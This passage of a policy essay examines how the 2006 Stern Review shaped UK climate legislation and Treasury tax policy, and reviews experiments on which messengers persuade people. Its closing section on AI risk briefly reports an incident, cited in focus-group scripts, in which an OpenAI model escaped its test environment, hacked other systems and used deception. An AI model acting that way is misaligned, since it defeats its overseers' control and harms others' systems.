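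The studies are not fully independent of one another either. Carter worked on two of them, which probably drew on many of the same interviews, and Carter and Childs quote people from the Institute for Government's research. Memories and second-hand accounts also contain errors about simple facts. For example, Fankhauser and colleagues credit the Conservatives with launching the MPs' motion, but it was part of the Friends of the Earth campaign.

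### Did the review cause the Act?

The Centre for Public Impact's *Green legislation* describes how the government commissioned Stern to make the economic case for action while environmental groups lobbied for legally binding targets. The Act came mainly from the lobbying. Before Stern published his review, there was already a draft bill, the opposition parties supported one, hundreds of MPs had signed the motion, and the environment secretary had promised to legislate.

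The Act's contents also came from elsewhere. The five-year budgets were Worthington's idea. Cameron had included an independent committee in a model bill that he published days before the review. The 60% target came from the Royal Commission and the 80% target from the Committee on Climate Change. Stern's first recommendation was to put a price on carbon, but the Act has no carbon tax or large new trading scheme at its centre, so ministers who had set out to turn the review into law would probably have written a different Act. One person interviewed by Fankhauser and colleagues recalled that those involved had discussed relying more on emissions trading but dropped the idea.

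Without the Stern review, ministers would very probably still have announced a climate bill in November 2006. Carter and Childs, who interviewed Miliband's special adviser, say Miliband decided on a bill because the other two parties had already backed one. Stern's team worked inside government, so ministers could have learned what was in the review before it was published. A draft might have reassured Brown in September, when Cameron's announcement forced ministers to decide, but neither of Carter's studies has evidence of this.

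### Did it weaken the objection to cost?

A senior civil servant told Carter and Jacobs that the Stern Review was "really very important in building the economic case" for acting now. Business groups began to talk about a "low carbon economy", often quoting Stern directly. One was the UK Business Council for Sustainable Energy, whose members included all the major energy utilities.

Official documents also show the Stern review's influence, since officials cited it when they justified their decisions. When the Committee on Climate Change recommended the 80% target, it estimated the cost at 1% to 2% of GDP in 2050 and noted in support that Stern's figures were of the same order of magnitude. The government's impact assessment of March 2009 also cited Stern's range, and put the Act's total costs at £324 billion to £404 billion and its benefits at £457 billion to £1,020 billion. That version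 of the assessment came out after the Act had passed, so it can't have swayed the vote, but the committee gave its advice before the Act passed.

They may not have needed it, since the DTI had published a similarly reassuring estimate in 2003. The bill was also hard to attack on cost because it imposed no immediate charges. Friends of the Earth had deliberately left out how Britain should meet the targets, and avoided a row over nuclear power by not ruling it out. Carter and Childs think this is a large part of why so many MPs felt able to sign.

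Stern's global calculation also did not resolve the business objection to Britain acting first. According to Rutter and Marshall, analysts at Defra tried to show that moving first would bring an economic advantage, but failed. Ministers went ahead with the bill anyway.

The accounts conflict most over the Treasury. Rutter and Marshall think Stern changed more minds there than anywhere else, while Carter and Jacobs describe how other institutions took control of climate policy away from it. In September 2006 Miliband set up the Office of Climate Change, with staff from all the main departments, to draft the bill. EU targets, the new energy and climate department and the independent committee then weakened the Treasury further. The Treasury opposed the EU targets in 2007 and had misgivings about the first carbon budgets in 2009. If Stern had thoroughly converted the Treasury, his allies would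 not have needed to bypass it in so many ways. The two accounts could still both be right if Treasury officials accepted that climate change deserved priority but still resisted particular ways of paying to address it.

The review may have mattered most in October 2008, when ministers raised the target and MPs passed the bill during a banking crisis. Worries about cost should have been strongest then. Carter and Jacobs argue that Stern's economic framing helped ministers present low-carbon investment as a source of jobs in a recession. That is plausible, though the parties were still competing to look green and would have found it awkward to back out. Neither Carter and Jacobs nor Carter and Childs identify a minister or official who dropped an objection to the cost after reading Stern.

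## What the Treasury did afterwards and how long the agreement lasted

Brown's first chance to act on the Stern Review was the Pre-Budget Report, the Treasury's autumn statement of tax and spending plans, on 6 December 2006, five weeks after the review's launch. He raised the tax on flying but did little else that voters would notice. His successors were mostly just as cautious about taxes that people pay directly. The agreement between the parties lasted fifteen years beyond Brown's government and ended in October 2025, when the Conservatives promised to repeal the Climate Change Act.

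### The first tax decisions

HM Treasury's *2006 Pre-Budget Report* welcomed the review and said its "key conclusions are in line with the Government's existing policy", which implied that the Treasury had nothing new to do. Its summary of the review included the lower estimate of climate damage, 5% of world GDP, but left out the higher estimate of 20%.

| Announced in December 2006 | What came of it |
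|---|---|
| Air passenger duty doubled from February 2007 | Later governments kept it and raised it further |
| Fuel duty up 1.25p a litre, in line with inflation | Cut by 1p in 2011 and in effect frozen since |
| All new homes to be "zero carbon" by 2016 | Dropped by the Treasury in July 2015 |
| A decision in 2007 on backing a plant to capture and store carbon | Two competitions for funding, in 2007 and 2012, neither of which produced a plant |
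| Landfill tax up £3 to £24 a tonne, with steeper rises under consideration | £80 a tonne by 2014 |

The rise in air passenger duty, from £5 to £10 on an economy ticket to most of Europe, only reversed a cut Brown had made in 2001. The rate had already been £10 in November 1997, according to ONS (2015), the government's statistics office.

The increase in fuel duty came several months late, because the Treasury had twice put it off while oil was expensive. Duty was still 15% lower in real terms than in 1999, when Brown abolished the automatic annual increases known as the escalator. But the Treasury had a better case here than environmentalists allowed. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3kg of carbon dioxide, so Stern's $85 a tonne works out at roughly 10p a litre, and duty was already more than 48p. (Drivers also cause congestion and accidents, so this doesn't prove that the duty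 was high enough.)

Policy on home heating was much further from Stern's advice. Johnson, Leicester and Levell (2010) point out in *Environmental Policy Since 1997*, an Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) assessment of Labour's record, that households paid no carbon tax on gas and a reduced rate of VAT, which amounts to a subsidy. Brown left both policies unchanged.

### The share of revenue

Labour had promised in 1997 to shift taxes from "goods" such as jobs to "bads" such as pollution. Three days after the launch of Stern's review, BBC News' *Green tax take 'lower than 1997'* (2006) reported an IFS finding that environmental taxes made up a smaller share of government revenue than when Labour took office. Brown argued that such taxes were only one way to cut emissions.

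Statisticians have since revised what they count, so the columns below are not comparable with one another.

| Year | Figures published 2008–10 | Published 2015 | Published 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 9.5% | | 8.4% |
| 1998 | | 8.6% | |
| 1999 | 9.7% | | |
| 2006 | 7.6% | 6.6% | |
| 2008 | 7.1% | | |
| 2009 | 7.9% | 7.6% | |
| 2014 | | 7.5% | |
| 2024 | | | 5.4% |
| 2025 | | | 5.1% |

The share kept falling for two years after the review and in 2008 reached its lowest level since 1980. Much of the rise in 2009 was due to the recession, which cut revenue from other taxes. That year was also the first in which the ONS counted money from the EU carbon market. But in 2014, after the recession, the share was still about a point above its 2006 level, so the Treasury had not entirely retreated in those years.

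The long decline afterwards came mostly from taxes on petrol and diesel. Fuel duty raised about £27 billion in 2014 and £24.5 billion in 2025, without adjusting for inflation. According to the ONS's *UK Environmental Accounts* (2026), total environmental taxes were 1.8% of GDP in 2025, the lowest share since the series began in 1997.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of policy, because a tax that changes behaviour shrinks its own base and regulation raises no money. Johnson and colleagues also found that the average share across 30 developed countries fell from 7.5% to 6.6% between 1997 and 2007, so Britain was not unusual. They doubted that changed behaviour explained much of the British decline, because drivers respond only weakly to fuel prices in the short run.

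### Stern's numbers in the rule book

The review had a clearer effect on how officials judged projects. Since 2002 they had valued the damage from a tonne of carbon at about £70, or £19 for a tonne of carbon dioxide. In December 2007 Defra replaced this with a "shadow price" of about £25 a tonne of carbon dioxide, rising each year. Defra based the price on the Stern Review's estimate of about $30 for a world that succeeds in stabilising greenhouse gases, rather than on its much higher estimate of $85. Adjusted for inflation, the new value was close to the old one.

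The agreement lasted nineteen months. In July 2009 the new energy and climate department began basing the carbon price on the cost of meeting Britain's legal targets instead of the damage caused by emissions. For emissions outside the EU carbon market, the price was about £60 a tonne in 2020, rising to £200 by 2050. Appraisers therefore had a high carbon price, but it came from the Climate Change Act rather than Stern's estimate of the damage.

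The Treasury also made a small concession on the discount rate. In 2008 it allowed officials to test very long-term projects at a rate starting at 3%, alongside the usual 3.5%, but both were still well above the 1.4% Stern had used.

Spending on environmental protection kept rising after the review. It went from £4.9 billion in 1996–97 to £10.5 billion in 2008–09, after inflation, and grew fastest in the last four years. However, around 60% of the money went on managing waste. In response to the financial crisis, the Treasury put £535 million into a "green stimulus", out of a package worth about £20 billion. Stern was by then recommending that governments devote around a fifth of their stimulus to green investment. UK Parliament's *Report on environment and the economy* (2009) records a complaint from the Environmental Audit Committee, the MPs who check the government's environmental record,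 that most of the £535 million was not new money. The Treasury had brought it forward from 2010–11 and would have to cut later spending to compensate.

### What MPs concluded

The same committee had examined the 2006 Pre-Budget Report alongside the Stern Review. It published *Pre-budget 2006 and the Stern Review* (Yeo, 2007), which contained 40 conclusions and recommendations, on 19 March 2007, two days before the next budget. Tim Yeo, its Conservative chairman, called the Treasury's response to the evidence on climate change "grossly inadequate". *Brown's pre-Budget report 'grossly inadequate'* quotes him as saying that the response's "lack of boldness" raised major doubts about whether the Treasury was serious about Stern's advice on domestic policy. Most of the committee's members were Labour. According to edie, they welcomed the higher duty on flights but thought it did not go nearly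 far enough, and could not understand why airlines charged no VAT.

A year later they were harsher. In March 2008 BBC News reported that they thought the Treasury had "continually demonstrated a lack of ambition and imagination" on green taxes and saw little sign of ministers acting on Stern's recommendations. Yeo still thought the review had helped change the debate on the economics of climate change.

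The Treasury Committee, which oversees the ministry, held a separate inquiry into what the review implied for Treasury policy. The House of Commons' *Treasury Committee* dates the inquiry's report to February 2008 and the government's reply to 30 April. The need for an inquiry fifteen months after the launch suggests that the implications were not obvious from the Treasury's behaviour.

The coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats that took office in 2010 promised to raise the share of revenue from environmental taxes, but it cut fuel duty in its 2011 budget. UK Parliament's *Report Published Budget 2011 and environmental taxes* quotes Joan Walley, Yeo's Labour successor, telling the Treasury to "stop giving green taxes a bad name". Her committee also asked which taxes the promise covered. UK Parliament's *Budget 2011 and Environmental Taxes* (2012) reports that ministers took nearly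 seven months to reply and then ignored the question.

Later in 2012, HM Treasury said it would count as environmental only those taxes whose primary purpose was to change behaviour, which excluded fuel duty and air passenger duty. On this definition, environmental taxes raised £3.1 billion in 2011–12, compared with the £40.2 billion that ONS counted for 2011. The narrower list is defensible, since fuel duty exists mainly to raise money. But the Treasury had already planned a new tax on power stations that would count, so the promise became easy to keep. A ministerial table from that July, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2012), covered a broader list of taxes, whose share of revenue was forecast to fall from 6.9% to 6.5%.

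### Why the Treasury moved slowly

The Treasury explained that it preferred emissions trading. In a trading scheme the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell the right to emit, so the market sets the price. Stern had accepted trading as an alternative to a tax, and the Treasury described the EU market, which covered about half of Britain's emissions, as its "principal pricing instrument". It is therefore a little unfair to judge the Treasury by its taxes alone.

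The Treasury had wanted the smallest cut on offer for the market's next phase, although a finance ministry relying on trading should have wanted a tight limit, because a generous one makes permits cheap. Britain also planned to auction only 7% of its permits and give companies the rest free. By 2010, Johnson and colleagues judged the market price too low to achieve the targets that Britain and the EU had accepted. Trading also didn't cover emissions from gas boilers or cars.

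Fear of voters explains more of what the Treasury did. The fuel protests of 2000 had cost it about £1 billion in fuel duty, and the taxes that stalled afterwards were the ones people see at the petrol pump or would have seen on a gas bill. Landfill tax, which councils and waste companies pay, more than tripled in seven years with hardly any public argument. Households don't pay it directly, nor do they directly pay the carbon price floor, which the Treasury introduced in April 2013 to top up the EU carbon price for power stations. The floor was probably the closest the Treasury came to following Stern, and it helped drive coal out of electricity generation. But George Osborne, by then Chancellor, soon capped the top-up at £18 a tonne, citing the cost to industry and households.

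Others blame the Treasury as an institution, and its resistance did continue long after its misgivings about the first carbon budgets. In June 2019 the *Financial Times* reported a letter from the Chancellor, Philip Hammond, warning that a net zero target would cost more than £1 trillion. Chancellors of both parties took similar positions, which suggests that officials' habits mattered as well as ministers' nervousness. But an institution opposed to carbon taxes on principle would not have created the price floor. The Treasury seems to have been willing to tax carbon when it could raise money without provoking protests.

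All of this is consistent with the Treasury's decision to commission Stern. The review was published under Stern's name, so the Treasury could welcome it without committing itself to any tax rate. Brown got credit in October for taking climate change seriously, and the politically difficult tax decisions would not have come until December, had he chosen to make them.

Emissions still fell, and by 2024 they were 41.8% below their 1990 level on the ONS's measure, mainly because the energy industry's emissions had fallen by two-thirds. That industry paid a carbon price and received large subsidies for renewable power, which customers funded through their bills. Britain therefore adopted part of what Stern recommended, in the sector where voters were least likely to notice a tax.

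### How the parties fell out

After the near-unanimous vote of 2008, the agreement lasted through a recession and a change of government. Osborne told his party conference in 2011 that Britain would cut emissions no faster than its European neighbours, but he did not try to repeal the Act. In February 2015 the leaders of the three main parties, David Cameron, Ed Miliband and Nick Clegg, signed a joint pledge to keep working towards the carbon budgets whoever won the coming election.

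The agreement reached its high point in June 2019, when Theresa May's Conservative government replaced the 80% target with net zero by 2050. Net zero means that any remaining emissions are balanced by removing the same amount from the atmosphere. Because clean technology had become cheaper, the Committee on Climate Change estimated that net zero would cost 1% to 2% of GDP in 2050, the same range it had given for the 80% target eleven years earlier. That estimate helped May overrule her Chancellor, and MPs approved the change without a formal vote.

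Four years later the Conservatives began to retreat. In September 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, postponed the ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035, citing the cost to families. Kemi Badenoch, who became leader after the party lost the 2024 election, said in March 2025 that net zero by 2050 was impossible without a serious fall in living standards. That October she promised to repeal the Climate Change Act and replace it with a strategy for cheap and reliable energy. Theresa May called this a catastrophic mistake, and the CBI also defended the Act.

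Badenoch was disputing that cutting emissions is affordable, the claim that had made the Stern Review useful to politicians. Energy bills had risen sharply since 2021, mostly because of gas prices, though network and policy costs also contributed. Supporters of repeal could also point to a condition in the review. The Treasury wrote in its 2006 summary that the cost could be limited to around 1% of world GDP "if there is coordinated multilateral action". Even in 2006, Britain produced about 2% of the world's carbon dioxide. The United States was leaving the Paris climate agreement for a second time, so coordinated action looked less likely than it had when the review was published.

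Still, the Conservatives probably reversed their position more because of electoral competition than because of new evidence. Renewable power had become far cheaper since 2006, which strengthened Stern's case on cost. Cameron had sought votes in the centre, where being green helped him, but Badenoch was losing votes to Reform UK, a party to her right that rejected net zero and had overtaken the Conservatives in the polls. Stern's economic argument had given politicians a good reason for a policy that already suited them, but it was not enough to keep the Conservatives committed once their electoral incentives changed.

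The Act has outlasted the agreement. It was still in force in late 2026, when Labour was in office. Repealing it would need a new majority in Parliament, and the next election is not due until 2029.

Stern has used the anniversary to argue that he was right. In *The lessons of my 2006 landmark climate review matter more than ever*, Stern (2026) told readers of Parliament's in-house magazine on 27 November that his conclusion about the cost of inaction was "even stronger now". He revised his policy advice in an article for Prospect. He wrote that carbon pricing is still crucial, but that governments also have to support research, help capital markets manage risk, and plan cities, transport and power grids. He conceded that the change will have "winners and losers", which much of the argument over green taxes had been about.

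Stern was less careful about how far the goal has moved. He recalled that in 2006 "we spoke of" cutting global emissions by 80% between 1990 and 2050, but the Treasury's summary that December gave a cut of at least 25% from current levels by 2050. The review had given 80% as the cut the world would eventually need, without setting 2050 as the deadline. Net zero by 2050 is a much more demanding target than the one Stern costed at 1% of GDP, so its supporters need newer cost estimates.

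Stern also called it "absurd" to describe net zero as ideological, because "it is basic physics". Physics does explain why emissions must eventually reach net zero for temperatures to stop rising, but it can't determine how quickly Britain should get there or who should pay. Ministers had wanted an economist to address those questions.

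## Why an economist might be believed, and what experiments on messengers find

Experiments give some support to one popular explanation of Stern's influence, that a warning is more persuasive when it comes from an unlikely source. They give much less support to the idea that people defer to economists. Nobody appears to have tested a finance ministry as the messenger, and most of the experiments recruited ordinary Americans, who may not react as a British cabinet would.

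### Five explanations

Ministers may have listened to Stern simply because he measured harm in the units they use. A chancellor cannot easily weigh half a metre of sea-level rise against a hospital programme, but can weigh 5% of GDP against 1%. If so, it hardly matters who does the sum, and David King's estimate of the damage from one London flood should have had a similar effect in 2004. No new tax followed, but his case is an imperfect test because his figure covered only one flood, while Stern's covered the world economy.

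Another possibility is that Stern's advice persuaded people because it seemed to go against the Treasury's interest. People expect a finance ministry to resist expensive plans, so when one publishes a report in favour of spending 1% of GDP, they may conclude that the evidence must be strong. If so, the same 700 pages from Greenpeace would have changed few minds, and the Treasury's version would be less persuasive to anyone who suspected that ministers picked the author to get that answer.

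The review could also have mattered without persuading anybody outside the Treasury. The Treasury was likely to oppose climate policies, but would have found them harder to block once its own senior economist had published the case for one. If that happened, environment ministers should have started winning arguments with the Treasury that they used to lose. The Treasury's opposition to the EU's climate targets in 2007 is evidence against this explanation.

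Economists also have a standing in government that other experts lack. If that standing explains Stern's reception, any equally eminent economist could have had the same effect from a university, and criticism from other eminent economists should have undone much of it. The criticism from Nordhaus and Weitzman had little political effect, although it came late.

Finally, the review may have given politicians and companies a respectable reason to say what they already thought. If so, the people who quoted Stern most should have held much the same views before October 2006, and few should be able to name a belief he changed. This explanation fits the British record better than the other four. Party leaders had taken their positions before the launch, and the companies that praised the review already had environmental programmes.

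A report gives a politician cover only if somebody finds its author credible, so the cover explanation does not really compete with the others. A politician looking for cover will therefore want an author whom the audience would not expect to agree with the policy.

### How a surprising source changes a belief

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why the source matters. A warning is informative only if the person giving it would probably have kept quiet if there were no danger.

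Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that climate change warrants costly action, and then a campaign group says that it does. The listener thinks the group would say this with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false, because campaign groups usually sound the alarm. In 1,000 such situations, action would be warranted in 300, and the group would say so in 285 of them. Action would not be warranted in the other 700, but the group would still say it was in 560. The warning would therefore be correct in 285 of 845 cases, or about 34%, which is only slightly more than the listener's original 30%.

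Now a finance ministry gives the same warning. The listener thinks it would do this with probability 0.6 if action were warranted, because finance ministries are slow to admit such things, and with probability 0.1 if it were not. Out of 1,000 situations, the ministry gives 180 correct warnings and 70 false ones, so the listener's belief that action is warranted rises to 72%. The ministry misses four in ten real dangers, more than the campaign group does, but its warnings are much more credible.

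| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if action is warranted | Chance of warning if it is not | First chance divided by second | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 34% |
| Finance ministry | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 72% |
| Finance ministry, author picked for the answer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 34% |

Only the ratio in the fourth column affects the result. A 30% chance is the same as odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying those odds by 6 gives 18 to 7, or 72%. If the listener decides that the ministry picked its author for the answer, and so would have issued the warning half the time even without a danger, the ratio drops to 1.2 and the ministry is no more convincing than the campaigners. A listener who thinks it equally likely that the author was or wasn't picked for the answer should average the two chances of a false warning, 0.1 and 0.5, and will end up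 at 46%.

The same reasoning applies to the opposite finding. If the finance ministry reported that no costly action was needed, belief would fall from 30% to 16%. If a campaign group said so, belief would fall further, to about 10%, because people don't expect campaigners to say that.

These probabilities are invented, and they describe a listener's beliefs about the source, which may be wrong. There is little sign that Brown chose Stern for his conclusion, but a report against the government's own policy was always unlikely. Anyone in Whitehall who knew this had reason to put the chance of a false alarm well above 0.1. A newspaper reader, or an official in Beijing, might have seen only that a finance ministry supported cutting emissions. If surprise made the review persuasive, it should have impressed people more the less they knew about how it came about.

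### Republicans who accept climate science

In the best-known experiment on surprising messengers in climate politics, *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018), people read a short article in which a US Republican politician cast doubt on the science. One group read only the article. The others also read a correction setting out the scientific consensus, attributed to climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians. Everyone then answered questions about whether scientists agree, whether humans affect the climate and how serious the problem is.

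The two researchers described their samples and results for general readers in The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science* (2018). They recruited 970 people for a pilot and 1,338 for the main study through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Corrections from scientists had a moderate effect on average. Republicans and independents responded most to a correction from a Republican, which influenced their view of how serious climate change is up to 15% more than the same facts from a scientist. Corrections from Democrats had the least effect.

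Unlike a scientist, however, a Republican politician who accepts climate science is both speaking against the party line and, for Republican readers, a member of their own side. People might simply trust their own side. But Democrats in the sample agreed with the science more after a correction from a Republican than after one from a Democrat, which is the best evidence that surprise matters too. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that the stance persuades because it is rare and can be politically risky. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his party's primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change.

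The 15% is the largest difference they report, and people gave their answers minutes after reading the article. American climate politics is also more partisan than Britain's was in 2006. Benegal says in UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* that partisanship increasingly affects how credible people find scientists. That would give a Republican messenger an advantage that a British messenger might not have had.

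If the result does apply to Britain, it may be better evidence for Cameron's influence than for Stern's. Cameron, a Conservative leader demanding binding emissions targets, was the closest British equivalent to a Republican who accepts climate science. Almost everyone who has interviewed the people behind the Climate Change Act gives him much of the credit for it.

### What economists' standing consists of

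*The Superiority of Economists* (Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, 2015) describes a hierarchy among the social sciences, with economics at the top. In the United States, where its evidence comes from, economists earn more than other social scientists and often teach in business schools or work as consultants. Citations in their journals show that they pay little attention to neighbouring disciplines, and they tend to be confident of their place in the hierarchy. This evidence does not show that ministers listen to economists.

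Berman and Hirschman, two American sociologists, start from a puzzle about economists' influence. Economics is the only social science with its own office in the White House, the Council of Economic Advisers, and it has monetary policy to itself at the central bank. Yet politicians regularly reject what economists agree on, including carbon taxes, which are still as hard as ever to sell to voters. A carbon price was Stern's first recommendation, so his profession's prestige evidently did not win support for the part of his advice that cost voters money.

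Hirschman and Berman argue that most of economists' influence on policy is indirect. In *Do economists make policies* (2014), they distinguish the profession's general authority from the jobs economists hold in government and from the tools they have taught others to use, such as cost–benefit analysis and GDP. In their summary for OUPblog, *The Influence of Economists on Public Policy* (2015), they write that politicians can reject an economist's recommendation while still thinking about the problem in an economist's terms.

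The British government had many people who thought in those terms. The economist Paul Ormerod notes that the civil service employed six economists before Harold Wilson's government doubled the number in 1964. By the time Ormerod was writing there were 1,400, not counting those at the Bank of England and the regulators, and much of the expansion came under Gordon Brown. LPE Project's *When it comes to the history of economics*, an essay on a later book by Berman, lists "second-guessing experts in other fields" among the services that government economists provide.

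This suggests that a version of the units explanation could hold even if nobody was impressed by Stern. A climate scientist's recommendation had to get past officials who would ask what it cost and what it was worth. Stern, who headed their profession, answered both questions in the form they required, though they could still dispute the discount rate he used.

### Whether the public defers to economists

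Ordinary people seem to give economists much less credit. Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared how 41 senior American economists and a representative sample of households answered 19 policy questions (reported in Chicago Booth's *Economists versus everyone else*, 2013). Where the economists agreed most strongly, the public usually disagreed with them. In one wave of the survey, respondents read in the questions that nearly all economic experts held a particular view. This usually reduced the disagreement only very slightly, according to the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour (2013).

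In *Economists and public opinion*, Johnston and Ballard (2016) told Americans how economists' opinions were distributed on five policy issues. Respondents' trust in economists was lukewarm, and their opinions changed by a small to moderate amount. Their opinions changed more when the researchers attributed the same consensus to a sample of the general public. They changed less on symbolic issues than on technical ones. On symbolic issues, people tended to trust economists when doing so helped them keep the opinion they already had.

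Meyers (2019), in *Inducing Feelings of Ignorance Makes People More Receptive to Expert (economist) Opinion*, repeated part of this with 204 people. They rated one statement about trade with China and one about the gold standard, before and after seeing what others thought. They shifted towards the majority view in both cases, but no further when it came from professional economists than when it came from the general public.

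Meyers then had 399 new participants explain in as much detail as they could how trade with China affects the American economy, before showing them anyone else's opinion. Most people overestimate how well they can explain such things until they try. Afterwards, participants moved much further towards the economists than towards the public. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.22 for economists and 0.05 for the public. In a third study, with 401 people, it made no difference whether they had tried to explain trade or how a city recycles its rubbish, so feeling ignorant in general was enough to produce the shift.

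This may be relevant to Stern's audience. By his own account, the leaders at Gleneagles knew little about the economics of climate change, and probably few people who opened a 700-page report on the subject thought they had nothing to learn. But politicians are also used to giving opinions on things they have not studied, and no one made them write an explanation first.

Many people disregard economists even without a reason to distrust their motives. *I know best* (Agranov, Elliott and Ortoleva, 2024) reports a November 2020 experiment in which 3,000 Americans predicted whether unemployment and inflation would each rise or fall, with $10 at stake. Participants could then choose to switch their prediction if at least 90% of a group of economists, at institutions such as the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England, predicted the opposite. The economists were making their own predictions for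 the same prize, so they had no reason to mislead anyone. Only 24% of participants chose to follow them on unemployment and 34% on inflation. Between 14% and 16% chose to follow other people of about their own age.

In terms of the Bayesian example, these participants doubted that economists could tell a true prediction from a false one. Someone who thinks a finance ministry's economists are guessing will give the two probabilities the same value, so the warning will tell them nothing, however surprising it is. Advice that goes against the adviser's own interest is therefore more persuasive only to listeners who already think the adviser is competent.

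Den Haan, Ilzetzki and colleagues (2016) point out in *Brexit and the economy* that most economic studies published before the 2016 referendum found that leaving the European Union would make Britain worse off. Voters chose to leave. This is a large example, but it was not a controlled experiment. The Treasury also published warnings, but the Chancellor was campaigning to stay in, so anyone would have expected it to do so.

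### How officials respond to research

Two groups of economists have studied people who run local governments. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's national association of municipalities. In their first experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores. The officials could then give up lottery tickets for a trip to the United States in exchange for the results of a real evaluation. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36, and after seeing the results, they revised their estimates towards the findings. They gave more weight to larger studies. About a quarter did not revise their estimates.

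The second experiment measured what mayors did. The researchers randomly selected about half of 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters for taxpayers, which studies had shown to increase payment. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities in the comparison group were sending such letters. Attending the session had raised the chance of sending them by 10 percentage points. Since most invited mayors did not attend, the invitation itself must have raised that chance by about 4 points on average.

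This is good evidence that research can change what elected leaders do, at least when the policy is cheap and meets little opposition. We learn little from it about messengers, because the mayors heard the findings from an association they trusted and from researchers at well-known universities. Hjort and colleagues leave to future research whether a less credible source would have worked as well. They also concede that a recommendation without any evidence behind it might have had a similar effect.

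American cities were less responsive, even to research they had helped to carry out. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 cities. Each trial tested a message, such as a letter or email, meant to prompt people to do something like pay a bill on time. In 52 of the trials, the city had not sent such a message before. The cities later used the tested version after only 27% of the trials.

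| Result of the trial | Share adopted | Share that experts predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No effect or a negative one | 25% | 11% |
| Positive, but possibly due to chance | 25% | 23% |
| Positive and statistically significant | 30% | 47% |

In a policy brief by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024), 118 researchers and practitioners predicted that the strength of the evidence would affect adoption far more than it did. The differences in actual adoption are small enough to be chance. Adoption depended instead on whether the city had been sending a similar message before the trial. If it had, it adopted the new wording 67% of the time, compared with 12% when the whole message was new. When the researchers asked what would help cities adopt more of the successful versions, city employees ranked priority from decision-makers near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

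Stern's reception fits this in one respect, because officials already had a carbon value for appraising projects and replaced it with one based on his estimate within fourteen months. But organisational routine can't explain why Brown left the reduced VAT on household gas alone, since a chancellor can change a tax rate in any budget. These letters also had no political opponents. For climate taxes, the closest equivalent to "priority from decision-makers" would have been a chancellor's willingness to annoy motorists, which a review could not create.

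### Who is believed about AI risk

Researchers studying AI have recently varied the dangers they describe to people more often than the messenger. A team at the University of Zurich, for example, ran three experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, comparing headlines about catastrophe with headlines about present harms. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk that March, so everyone heard the same messenger.

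In one large experiment that did vary the source, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) showed 2,142 Americans either good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to a scientist or to a journalist. Bad news from a scientist lowered people's rating of that effect by 28 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and the same news from a journalist lowered it by 30. Good news raised the rating by about 20 points whichever source it came from. The messenger made a detectable difference to only one of the outcomes measured, which was how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. However, the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, and neither source was saying anything surprising. The experiment tested whether a messenger's professional status matters, but not whether people are more persuaded by someone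 who speaks against their own interest.

Warnings from the heads of AI companies look more like advice against interest, since companies don't usually say that their own products could be catastrophic. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the firm held in July and August with conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to rate a script as they listened. The first version cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second version replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and used deception. This worked much better with both groups. The comparison is only suggestive, because there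 were only a few small groups and Engagious also changed other parts of the script.

The Bayesian example gives one reason the executives may have failed to convince people. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that talk of extinction serves the companies' interests. A listener who agrees will expect the companies to give the warning whether or not the danger is real, and so should learn almost nothing from it. The listener has no such reason to discount an incident, although the people reporting it might have motives of their own.

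Famous messengers may not have done much to engage the public either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings, including the Center for AI Safety's widely signed statement on extinction risk, increased public interest in regulating AI. Its explanation is that extinction is the wrong subject for engaging people, which would be true whoever gave the warning.

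Polls show whom people say they trust, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that they trusted university researchers most for guidance on AI safety, followed by international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody, rising to 26% among those who knew most about what AI can do. In a 2025–26 survey by DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, 73% of adults in Britain said scientists should take an active part in policy debates.

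### From the public to ministers

Researchers have studied politicians much less than voters. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) makes this point about surveys on AI, and messenger experiments have the same gap. We still have some grounds for guessing which results would hold for ministers, editors and company directors.

Ministers probably defer to economists more than the averages suggest. In the experiment by Agranov and colleagues, almost half of the young, highly educated, Democrat-leaning participants would follow the experts on inflation, compared with 18% of those who were older, less educated and Republican-leaning. Highly educated people are also influenced by the name attached to a claim. In *Who said or what said*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to judge statements by prominent economists, and randomly varied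 the name attached. The economists agreed less when the statement appeared to come from someone outside the mainstream or carried no name. If specialists judge arguments in their own field partly by the author, ministers reading outside their own field probably do too.

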